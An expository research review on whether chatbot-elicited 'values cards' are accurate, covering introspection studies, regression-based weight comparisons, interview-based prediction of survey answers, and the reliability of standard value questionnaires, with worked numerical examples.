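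Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit of a stocking, for example, sounds like a better reason for choosing it than its place on a table. If so, an outsider should be able to give the same explanation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and reported how much details such as a spilled cup of coffee had affected four judgments of her. Other people guessed the effects from a brief description of each detail. Their guesses correlated with the readers' reports at 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate about how the details affected judgments of intelligence. For the other three judgments, the correlations between the readers' reports and the real effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14.

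This is a serious worry for cards. Even a sincere father may tell the chatbot what a good father would look for when his son won't do his homework, rather than what he himself looks for.

But Nisbett and Wilson also grant that a person knows what he is attending to at any given moment. They doubt that he knows how the things he noticed affected what he did. On their view, the father could be right that he was looking for signs of curiosity even if those signs didn't affect his choice. They also expect reports to become less accurate and more stereotyped as time passes. That matters when people are interviewed about events from years ago, as the woman in the published transcript was when she talked about college.

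The stocking experiment has drawn strong criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat an argument from 1978 that position was the wrong thing to ask about. People usually inspected the stockings one at a time from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up with the rightmost pair. They would then be right to say that they had judged quality and to deny that they had chosen by position. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing flats from Monday to Thursday and taking the last one, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

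*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical paper from 2025, argues that the experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, not whether they knew the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Newell and Shanks add that in later experiments people did predict their own responses better than observers could. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that this understates the evidence, so the general dispute is unresolved. The stocking experiment seems to be weak evidence about cards either way, since the shoppers had no real differences in quality to attend to.

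Newell and Shanks also propose four standards for measuring what people are aware of when they decide. Questions should be about information relevant to the decision. People should answer during the decision or soon after it, with the same cues present. Irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look good, shouldn't affect their answers. The card interview does well on relevance, because the chatbot asks about attention itself. It does badly on the other three, because people answer long after the choice, without the cues, and describe their values to a chatbot that keeps praising or kindly summarising what they say.

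### Comparing stated weights with choices

Researchers can check people's reports without seeing inside their heads by looking for patterns in many choices. This is judgment analysis, or *policy capturing*, the method behind the tests in which students and doctors tried to recognise their own policies. In the simplest regression model, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

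Each $x$ is a feature of the option, such as how quiet a restaurant is, and each $w$ is the weight that the person gives it. If she chooses between options A and B, a common assumption is that the probability of choosing A depends on the difference in value:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_A-U_B)}}$$

The researcher finds the weights that best fit her choices, then compares them with the weights that she says she used.

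Early results were discouraging. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and found serious discrepancies between stated and estimated weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies found some correspondence. They suggested that these professionals were reciting rules from their training. To rule that out, they wanted researchers to check whether a stockbroker's stated weights predicted his own decisions better than the weights he would attribute to a colleague did.

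*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check with much more favourable results. In each of three studies, 300 Americans each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts.

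The shortcuts matter because earlier studies assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. If a man looks only at the size of a home and says so, a researcher who fits a model that adds up all the attributes could wrongly conclude that he doesn't know how he chooses.

For each participant, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine estimated ones. They also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' averages below are the participants' averages minus the reported gap between the two groups.

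| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used one attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The advantage over observers is more important for cards, because it suggests that participants knew something about themselves that their choices didn't reveal to others. If so, they weren't just reciting what people in general want from a home, or working out their weights from their own choices.

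This task differs greatly from a card interview. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they reported their weights straight afterwards. They were also given nine attributes to rate, whereas someone talking to the chatbot has to come up with the criteria. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how introspective people considered themselves didn't predict accuracy, so someone's feeling that the interview clarified her thinking is probably a poor guide to whether her card is right.

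Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, got less favourable results for choosing a high school, a decision that parents care about a great deal. In their first study, participants made 14 choices among sets of three hypothetical schools, which differed on seven attributes, including graduation rate and average test scores. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. These stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.52 on average, and across four studies the averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents did no better than other adults. In 16% to 21% of decisions, the stated weights favoured a different school from the estimated ones.

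Morris and colleagues calculated correlations across attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer calculated them across people for each attribute. Suppose everyone gives a lot of weight to graduation rates and little to parents' ratings, and everyone says so. If nobody knew how their own priorities differed from other people's, the correlation within each person would still be high, but the correlation across people would be close to zero. Cards have to capture how people differ, such as the difference between three kinds of honesty, so the comparison across people seems closer to what we need.

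However, the 0.52 may understate how well Cash and Oppenheimer's participants knew their own weights. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights. When the researchers simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly, the figure reached only 0.79. Real people also make careless choices, which the simulation left out, so the highest achievable figure was probably lower still.

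A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports limited awareness in food choice. For only 12.9% of 471 participants did the attribute they said mattered most also rank first in the ranking implied by their choices. Each participant made 27 choices involving nine attributes, so the implied rankings must have been quite noisy.

This research suggests that people often know roughly which named criteria affect their choices, especially when they are asked right after choosing. It gives much less reason to trust a list of criteria that someone recalls months later with a chatbot's help.

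### Watching people search for information

Weights come from people's final choices, but a card describes what they attend to while choosing. *Process tracing* records how people search for information before they choose. An eye tracker measures where a participant looks, in what order and for how long. An information board shows her a table of covered cells, perhaps with restaurants in the columns and features in the rows, and she has to open each cell to read it. Researchers can also combine process tracing with policy capturing, as *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* does with eye tracking.

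Some experimental evidence suggests that values direct this kind of attention. *Motivated Decision Making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) reports six studies of when values affect behaviour. Researchers primed environmental values, which means they brought them to mind without telling people to act on them. People then paid more attention to related information, gave it more weight, and made more environmentally friendly consumer choices. But Verplanken and Holland concluded that values had these effects only if something had activated them and they were central to how people saw themselves.

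This supports the link between values and attention that cards rely on, at least for a value the researchers picked in advance. It also suggests why a card could be accurate about some occasions and not others. A woman may care about the environment but not think of it in the supermarket unless something reminds her.

The interview itself brings a value to mind, which creates a problem for testing cards too. If a researcher tracked a participant's eyes straight afterwards, the participant might well attend to the criteria on her card because she had just been talking about them. It would be better to record her choices before the interview, or several weeks later in what looks like an unrelated study.

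Many criteria on cards would be hard to trace. Someone with the card Embodied Authenticity attends to sensations of openness or constriction, which an eye tracker can't detect. Even when a criterion concerns something visible, eye tracking may not show whether a diner looking at a photograph of a restaurant is judging how intimate it is or how expensive. Asking people to think aloud as they choose would catch more of these criteria, though talking may change what they attend to.

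### A worked example

Suppose Nina's card for choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend lists quiet, an unhurried pace and welcoming staff. Some weeks before her interview, a researcher gave her 100 choices between pairs of restaurants. Each restaurant either had or lacked each of these three features and a fourth, excellent food. An eye tracker recorded how long she looked at each piece of information, and afterwards she divided 100 points among the four features according to how much each had mattered. All the numbers are invented.

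| Feature | On her card? | Stated weight | Estimated weight ($w$) | Share of total estimated weight | Share of looking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Yes | 40% | 1.2 | 50% | 35% |
| Unhurried pace | Yes | 30% | 0.1 | 4% | 30% |
| Welcoming staff | Yes | 20% | 0.1 | 4% | 5% |
| Excellent food | No | 10% | 1.0 | 42% | 30% |

Suppose two restaurants are the same except that one is quiet but hurried and the other is noisy but unhurried. The estimated weights differ by 1.1, so Nina would be expected to choose the quiet one about 75% of the time. Her stated weights, scaled to the same total, would imply only 56%. Across all four features, the stated and estimated shares correlate at 0.13, but the rows are more informative than this single figure.

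Her card looks right about quiet. She says it matters, she looks for it and it changes what she chooses.

She also looks for an unhurried pace, but it hardly affects her choices. The card may describe her attention accurately and still predict her choices poorly. Or perhaps the restaurants in the experiment weren't hurried enough. If she only wants to avoid places that clear the table after an hour, and the "hurried" ones allowed two hours, she had no reason to reject them.

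Welcoming staff is the clearest mismatch, since she barely looked at the information about it and it made almost no difference to her choice. A defender of the card could argue that she judges how welcoming staff are when she walks in, rather than from a description. The researcher would then have to observe the choice she makes there.

Food had a large effect, although the card leaves it out. The omission may be correct, because a card should omit criteria that are only a means to something else. Nina may want good food only so that her friend agrees to come. But if sharing a good meal is part of what friendship means to her, the interview missed something.

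A person might also give a feature a large weight but spend almost no time looking at it, because she could take it in at a glance or infer it from something else, such as a photograph of the room.

Real cards contain no weights, so a researcher would mostly have to compare people. She could ask everyone to choose among the same restaurants, with features drawn from many different cards, and see whether people with quiet on their card look for it more and give it more weight than people without it. If they don't, the cards don't show how these people differ, even if everyone cares about quiet.

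### Is the criterion more than a means?

Even if what people say about attending to quiet perfectly matched their weights and looking times, that wouldn't show that quiet is constitutive. Nina may think of quiet as part of giving a friend her full attention. A woman who is hard of hearing and only wants to follow the conversation could make the same choices with the same eye movements, so neither measure would show why each woman attends to quiet.

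To check this, interviewers using Edelman's questions ask people whether they would drop a criterion if the reasons for it no longer held. But the answer is another self-report, and may be a flattering one. Few people would say they'd stop being honest with their friends if honesty stopped benefiting them.

A researcher could test this by repeating the restaurant choices, but telling participants that every table now has a device that makes voices perfectly clear, however noisy the room is. The woman who only wanted to follow the conversation should then stop caring about quiet. If Nina's weight for quiet falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, being able to hear accounts for about a sixth of quiet's effect on her choices.

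The remaining 1.0 could have other explanations. Noise may give her a headache, she may choose quiet places out of habit, or she may not believe in the device. The researcher can remove one purpose at a time but can never be sure of having thought of them all.

A fall in the weight would also be ambiguous. Suppose the researcher offered private booths instead, and Nina stopped caring whether the rest of the room was quiet. She may have wanted quiet for the sake of intimacy, and may see intimacy as part of friendship. If so, the experiment would show that her card listed the wrong criterion, but not that she lacked a value in this choice.

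People may give up a lot for something without caring about it for its own sake, so sacrifice isn't a decisive test. A driver will give up almost anything to keep his eyes on the road, but he does it to avoid a crash. Verplanken and Holland's finding about values that are central to the self offers another possible clue, since people may be more likely to regard such values as part of living well. This isn't decisive either, because a soldier may define himself by his vigilance and still be delighted to lose it when the war ends.

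The test has to include the person's own view, because the definition depends on it, but researchers can check whether that view is stable. Several weeks after the interview, they could ask Nina about quiet without showing her the card, and mix in criteria she has already described as mere means. If she says she would keep all of them, she is probably giving the answer that sounds best. Her claim about quiet becomes much more credible if she would happily drop the others but not quiet, and her choices change accordingly when the purpose behind each criterion disappears.

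## Do written value descriptions predict choices and judgments?

If Nina's card describes criteria that guide her choices, a stranger who reads it should be better at guessing which restaurants she will choose next month than someone who hasn't read it. Nobody appears to have published a test like this, and the 2023 trial didn't record participants' later choices.

A card shouldn't have to predict every choice, because people fall short of values they sincerely hold. But if reading someone's card didn't help anyone predict that person's choices over hundreds of cases, it would be hard to argue that the card records the criteria they choose by.

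The closest evidence comes from researchers who predicted people's answers and judgments from long interviews, summaries of their past ratings, and conversations about what counts as respectful.

### What would a card have to beat?

A high rate of correct predictions can mean very little. If 80% of parents would help with the first homework problem when a child gets stuck, a researcher who predicts this for everyone will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. What matters is *incremental prediction*, the accuracy a description adds to what simpler information about the person already predicts:

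$$\Delta = A(\text{simpler information} + \text{card}) - A(\text{simpler information})$$

Here $A$ is the share of choices that someone predicts correctly. A good test of cards would include four comparisons:

- The most popular answer requires no information about the individual at all.
- Demographics, such as age, religion and political party, are cheap to collect. A card about consulting the Bible may help a reader predict views on abortion only because it reveals that its owner is a conservative Christian.
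- An inventory score takes a participant a few minutes, and researchers have spent decades comparing such scores with behaviour. If a card adds nothing to the score, the interview wasn't worth the trouble for this purpose.
- The raw transcript contains everything the participant told the chatbot, so a card would do well just to match it.

Suppose a researcher predicts 74% of parents' later choices from demographics and inventory scores, 78% when she adds their cards, and 79% when she adds their full interview transcripts instead. The cards add four percentage points, and the software lost little when it condensed the interviews into cards. If the transcripts had raised accuracy to 85%, the software would have left useful information out of the cards. If neither the cards nor the transcripts had improved accuracy, the interviews would have contained nothing relevant to these choices.

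The choices also have to be ones the cards could help predict. A father's card about homework isn't meant to predict how he votes. And if nearly every parent makes the same choice, even a card that describes him perfectly can't predict much better than guessing the most common answer. The researcher should use choices for which different cards predict different answers, such as whether to let the boy finish taking a computer apart or send him back to his worksheet at the usual time.

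### How much does a long interview add?

In the largest relevant study, Park and colleagues measured how consistently people answer survey questions two weeks apart. They had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. They then gave each transcript to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to answer as that person would on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also tried giving the model other information, including the person's survey answers except the one it had to predict.

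| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The interview alone therefore closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and that rate. Adding the interview to the other survey answers raised the model's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. This is the study's closest equivalent to testing whether a card improves predictions beyond what an inventory provides.

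These interviews are much longer than cards and cover a whole life, and nobody turned them into a list of criteria or asked participants to endorse the result. The self-written paragraph is closer to a card in length, and participants could presumably recognise themselves in it, but a strong language model using it predicted their answers no better than if it had always guessed the most common answer. A card might do better, because the paragraph covered background and personality rather than what someone attends to in a particular choice.

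Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when Park and colleagues had a model reduce the interviews to bullet points, and to 67.1% when they randomly removed 80% of each transcript. This is encouraging for a procedure that condenses interviews of less than 15 minutes, as long as it keeps the right information.

However, much of the useful information in the interviews may have been facts that a card would leave out. For example, the survey asks about supervisors at work, and a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have one. For 200 participants, the researchers had a model check whether the person's interview contained the answer to each question. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. For questions about social and moral attitudes, which are closer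 to what cards cover, they had stated or implied the answer only 24% of the time. When participants had neither stated nor implied the answer, predictions from the interviews were still about five percentage points better than predictions from demographics.

The survey asks people what they think and how they live. To test whether interviews also helped predict what people do, the researchers had participants play five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. They put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's predictions missed by 0.27 on average with demographics and 0.28 with the two-hour interviews. The interviews therefore didn't help, since predicting the sample's average choice for everyone would also have missed by 0.28. Participants themselves played fairly consistently, and their choices two weeks apart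 differed by 0.21.

A model can have a high average error and still have some ability to predict which people will be more generous than others. In an earlier analysis with the older model GPT-4o, the correlation across people between predicted and actual choices, calculated within each game, averaged only 0.09.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, that would count against cards, which also come from what people say. But the interviews barely covered situations like the games. No participant had said how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. A card about dividing money between oneself and a stranger would at least concern the kind of choice the games involve.

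*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, repeats the often quoted original result that interview-based simulations were 85% accurate, and explains that this is relative to participants' own consistency. The revised figures are 69.4% for the simulations and 79.5% for participants' consistency, which gives a relative accuracy of 87%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure, so most of the 87% requires no knowledge of the individual.

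A very accurate card could predict a person's answers better than she repeats them, so people's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on prediction. If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time, two of her answers to it will match only about 79% of the time, but someone who always predicted her usual answer would be right 88% of the time.

The researchers also corrected several errors in the revision. For example, when calculating correlations, they had originally scored many survey answers against the wrong question's options. After the correction, the correlation for interview-based predictions with GPT-4o fell from 0.74 to 0.61. The researchers say that none of the corrections materially changed their results.

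### Can a short description of values replace past behaviour?

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested short texts that look more like cards. A language model read some of a person's ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and wrote a description of the values that might explain them. A second, smaller model then used this *value profile* to predict the same person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on other raters, so it had to learn how profiles relate to ratings in general.

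They measured how much each kind of information reduced the second model's average loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the rating the person in fact chose. The share of useful information that a profile keeps is

$$\frac{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{past ratings}}}$$

On the four largest of six datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. These four covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments. But each "rater" in the moral judgments dataset was a value, right or duty, so only three of the four results concern people.

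The 70% is the share of the useful information in past ratings that a profile keeps, not the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose the loss is 1.00 when the model has no information about the rater, 0.90 when it is given past ratings and 0.93 when it is given a profile. The profile keeps 70% of the useful information but reduces the loss by only 7%. If someone's past ratings barely help predict their future ones, a profile can keep nearly all of that information and still be of little use.

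Sorensen and colleagues also compared profiles with demographics in the five datasets that had demographic data. Profiles contained more useful information in four of them. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a lot. Giving the model both generally worked best, so the profiles seem to have added information that demographics lacked. This is the best available evidence that a written description of values can improve on predictions made from other information.

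But a value profile summarises what a person did on similar questions, whereas a card summarises what they told a chatbot about their choices. Phrases in the profiles, such as "High tolerance for offensive language", may not describe what the person attends to or regards as part of living well. The raters never saw their profiles, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of whether people feel well represented by them to future work. Their study therefore provides evidence of prediction but not endorsement, while the 2023 trial provides evidence of endorsement but not prediction.

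They mention that researchers could obtain profiles directly from people through a survey or another elicitation method. Someone could run their experiment with cards in place of the inferred profiles. Each participant would have an interview with the chatbot and rate new cases, and the second model would predict those ratings from the card, from a profile of the participant's earlier ratings, or from both. If the card improved predictions even when the model already had the profile, people would be telling the chatbot something missing from the profile of their past ratings.

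The researchers also tested shared profiles, which is relevant to how detailed cards need to be. They sorted raters into a few groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. With eight shared profiles, predictions of political opinions and toxicity ratings were about as good as with individual profiles. With only two, the model kept 51% of the useful information for political opinions and 60% for toxicity. The political groups largely separated liberals from conservatives. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments.

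The trial ended with 85 values, and its designers care about distinctions as fine as those between three kinds of honesty. If eight broad values predicted people's choices as well as all 85, the finer distinctions wouldn't improve the predictions, though they might still matter to the people who drew them or for the advice a chatbot gives.

### Does a conversation help predict someone's judgments?

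*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a procedure closer to the card interview to teach an AI system what each person means by a value such as respect. In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched simulated agents collect apples and garbage on a small grid where each agent owned an orchard. Participants commented on whether one agent had behaved respectfully. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 guessed which features of the agent's behaviour they were using, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Participants then judged 50 scenarios, and a language model used the whole conversation to predict their judgments of scenarios it hadn't been given.

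The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%. This averages the accuracy for respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. A version that included participants' comments on examples but not the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but with so few participants, the true improvement could plausibly be from 4 to 27 percentage points.

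The first study supports one of the main ideas behind cards. Blair and colleagues found 12 features that people used to judge respect. One participant looked only at whether agents stayed in their own part of the grid, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. A questionnaire item about the importance of respect would have captured almost none of these differences.

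Where people mostly agree, a good record of what others decided can predict a person's judgments better than a conversation with that person. Blair and colleagues trained small neural networks on participants' judgments alone. For the self-driving car, a network trained on everyone's judgments together scored 77%, well above the 65% from individual conversations. For respect, a network trained in the same way scored 48%, no better than guessing, because people disagreed so much. The comparison with conversations is uneven, since the network learned from 30 judgments per person and the language model saw only six examples.

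The predicting model received the full dialogue, including cases the participant had already judged, and these conversations didn't produce cards. The results therefore don't show how well a short list of criteria would predict judgments. Participants also judged the scenarios straight after the conversation, and several had changed their definition of respect when the chatbot suggested new features. The dialogue may have predicted their judgments partly because it had influenced them.

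### Does the credit belong to the description or the model?

In all these studies, a language model turns the description into a prediction, so a poor result may reflect the model rather than the description. Park and colleagues gave the interviews of 50 participants to several models with the same instructions. GPT-4o mini predicted 59% of survey answers correctly, GPT-4o about 66%, and the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol about 70%. A researcher who had only GPT-4o mini might have concluded that a two-hour interview predicts answers no better than always guessing the most common one. Part of that model's lower accuracy, however, came from sometimes failing to give a usable answer.

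In the economic games, the models tended to choose like a player who only wanted to maximise earnings, whatever description of the person they were given. If a model predicts by default that people will be selfish with money, even a perfect card about generosity may not change its prediction enough.

Models may also draw the wrong conclusion from people's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine, so an assistant could conclude either that she wants doctors who explain things or that she wants family doctors.

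To test whether models predict choices from values or from superficial features, the researchers invented users whose choices always paired the two. For example, a user might consistently prefer an AI system that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The researchers showed the models up to 40 such choices, then asked them to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm with informal language or justice with formal language. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised this to 33%.

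This result gives a reason to worry about profiles that a model infers from past ratings, since they may record a person's taste in style as a value. It doesn't show that the models were wrong about anyone, because the users were invented and nothing in their choices revealed whether they cared about harm or formality. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

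In a separate check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values were involved, and the models did well. People could also do this. When told which of two values a user preferred, in 91% of trials they expected the user to choose the option that expressed it. So a model may be able to use a value that someone has written down even if it struggles to find the same value in a list of choices. This would be an advantage of cards, but it also complicates the comparison with transcripts, because a card could beat the transcript it came from just by pointing the model to the relevant part.

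Good predictions can also be misleading. Language models are trained on text that shows which opinions tend to go together, so a model could predict someone's choices from a card by inferring what type of person would have it. Including demographics in the comparison removes some of this effect. A stricter test would replace each participant's card with one from a stranger of the same age, religion and party who had discussed the same scenario. If the predictions were just as good, the participant's own card would be adding only information about their type of person.

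Park and colleagues ran a similar check to answer a criticism by Peng and colleagues, who had found that simulated people resemble a generic person more than the individual they are supposed to represent. When the model was given only demographics, its answers matched a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. When it was given interviews and survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. Rich descriptions can therefore make predictions more individual, and a study of cards could use the same check.

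Leaving language models out would be a hard way to avoid the problem. A conventional statistical model could treat each of the 85 values as a category and estimate how the people in it choose, but the trial had only five or six people per value. It would be better to have human readers make the predictions too. If people and several different language models all predict more accurately with the right card than with a stranger's, the improvement probably comes from the card.

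### How noise hides a relationship

Even a perfect predictor would be limited by random error in the cards and in the choices. Suppose readers go through people's cards and score how strongly each person should favour quiet restaurants, and a researcher later records how often each person picks the quieter of two. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other, the correlation she observes will be

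$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of card scores} \times \text{reliability of choices}}$$

This is the *attenuation formula*. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, she will observe

$$0.50 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.35$$

Researchers can raise the second reliability by recording more choices per person. A single choice of where to have dinner also depends on the weather, the price and who else is coming, so it might have a reliability of only 0.2 as a measure of how much someone favours quiet. With the same cards, the observed correlation would be about 0.17. If each choice is equally informative and the errors are independent, the total over 16 choices would have a reliability of 0.8, and the observed correlation would double. A study that recorded only one later choice per person could easily miss a real effect.

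The reliability of the card scores is harder to deal with, because it is unknown. Suppose the researcher observes a weak correlation of 0.15, and the choices have a reliability of 0.8. The true correlation could be small or quite large:

| Reliability of card scores | True correlation implied by an observed 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the cards record something fairly accurately, but it has little to do with what people choose. Fixing that would require asking about something different. In the last row, what the interview is meant to measure matters a great deal to people's choices, but any one card is mostly noise, so longer or repeated interviews would be needed. In both cases a single card correlates with choices at only 0.15, so they are equally bad for someone who has to rely on one card today.

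Park and colleagues applied this correction to survey questions with ordered answers. The correlation between people's answers and predictions based on interviews and surveys rose from 0.64 to 0.74. The correction accounted for how much participants' answers changed over two weeks and how much the model's predictions changed between runs. But each person was interviewed only once, so it left out whatever would have changed in a second interview. For cards, which depend on a much shorter conversation and often on a single story, variation between interviews could be the largest source of error.

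## How well tested are the standard value inventories?

Nobody has measured how much values cards vary between interviews, but psychologists have collected this kind of evidence about value inventories for decades. They have asked the same people the same questions years apart, tried the questions in dozens of languages and compared the scores with behaviour. The results include some clear failures, so they give a realistic idea of how good a measure of values can be.

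The best-known inventories come from the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz. In the Rokeach Value Survey, people rank 18 goals, such as a world at peace, and 18 ways of behaving, such as being polite, by importance. In the Schwartz Value Survey, they mostly rate 57 abstract values. Abstract terms worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so Schwartz's later questionnaires describe people instead. The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of 19 values. A typical portrait for hedonism describes a woman who cares about having a good time. Respondents rate how much each person described is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

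Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations and vary in importance, so his questionnaires measure something different from cards. Evidence that they work doesn't validate cards, but we can still use the questionnaires' record to see which tests a measure of values can pass, and roughly how well.

Researchers also often correct ratings by subtracting a person's average across all the portraits from her score on each value. They call this centring, and it isn't possible with cards. Suppose one woman gives tradition a 5 and averages 5 overall, while another gives it a 4 and averages 3. The second woman's rating is lower, but tradition matters more to her relative to her other values. Centring removes the effect of a general habit of saying yes, which may have inflated endorsement in the 2023 trial. It doesn't help if people say yes only to the portraits they find admirable.

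### Do the answers for one value agree?

Someone who resembles one of the three portraits for a value should usually resemble the other two. Psychologists call this *internal consistency*, and they mostly measure it with Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $s_i^2$ is the variance of people's answers to item $i$, and $s_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, but answers differ between people, alpha is 1.

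Alpha depends heavily on the number of items. If all items have the same variance and an average correlation of $\bar r$ with each other, the formula becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

If a scale's items correlate at 0.3 on average, three items give an alpha of 0.56, six give 0.72 and twelve give 0.84. Alpha rises because random errors in different answers partly cancel out when there are more answers, even if the questions are no better.

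The largest test of the revised questionnaire covers 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, most of them national samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, report an average alpha of 0.70 for the 19 values. They accepted anything above 0.60 because each value has only three items, and 15 values passed in at least 41 groups. The other four did worse:

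| Value | Groups with alpha above 0.60 (of 49) | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 35 | 0.65 |
| Achievement | 27 | 0.60 |
| Personal security | 16 | 0.58 |
| Humility | 4 | 0.47 |

This is partly because the scales are short. An alpha of 0.47 from three items implies an average correlation of about 0.23 between them, and nine equally good items would raise alpha to 0.73. But the other values also have three items each, so the humility items do correlate less with each other than the items for other values.

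Schwartz and Cieciuch reply that humility lies between two broader motives, restraining oneself and putting other people first, and that three similar items may not capture both. They suggest accepting a low alpha for humility, since the scores may still help predict attitudes and behaviour. That is reasonable for research on large groups. But an alpha of 0.47 would mean that one person's score is typically off by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, so it would be risky to use the score to judge how humble that person is.

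A more general defence is that a high alpha can be a bad sign, because the easiest way to get one is to ask the same question three times. Two of the three achievement items are about having ambitions and being successful, and the third is about other people recognising one's achievements. Dropping the third would probably raise consistency per item, but the scale would cover less of what Schwartz means by achievement. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports alphas of 0.60 to 0.74 for the 21-item version and similarly explains that high alphas were not expected from two or three items about a broad topic.

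*Testing the Discriminant Validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire Items*, however, largely replicated an earlier finding in German samples that neighbouring values were hard to tell apart. The earlier researchers had attributed this to covering each value broadly rather than choosing closely similar items. The revised questionnaire partly solves this by dividing broad values into narrower ones. Schwartz (2021) reports in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that average alphas for his ten original values were 0.57 to 0.64 in the three older questionnaires and 0.77 in the revised one.

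Cards have no alpha because a participant doesn't answer several questions about the same value. But the definition of a value suggests a similar test. If people often use the attentional policies on a card together, then people who say they use one should be more likely to say they use the others. A researcher could mix up the policies from many cards, ask a new group which ones they use in the relevant choice, and check whether people who select one policy from a card tend to select the others from it.

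### Do people give the same answers later?

Some of the most detailed evidence about retests over weeks comes from a master's thesis, *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (Hollen, 1967). In 1966, Charles Hollen, a student of Rokeach, helped test an early version of the Rokeach Value Survey, which had 12 values on each list instead of 18. In that test, 210 students ranked the values twice, seven weeks apart. For each list, the median correlation between a student's two rankings was 0.65.

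That is less stable than it may sound. Hollen calculated that if every value on a student's list had moved by three places, the correlation between the two rankings would still be 0.62. He concluded that the lists were reliable enough to compare groups, but not to study how individuals' rankings correlate with other things about them.

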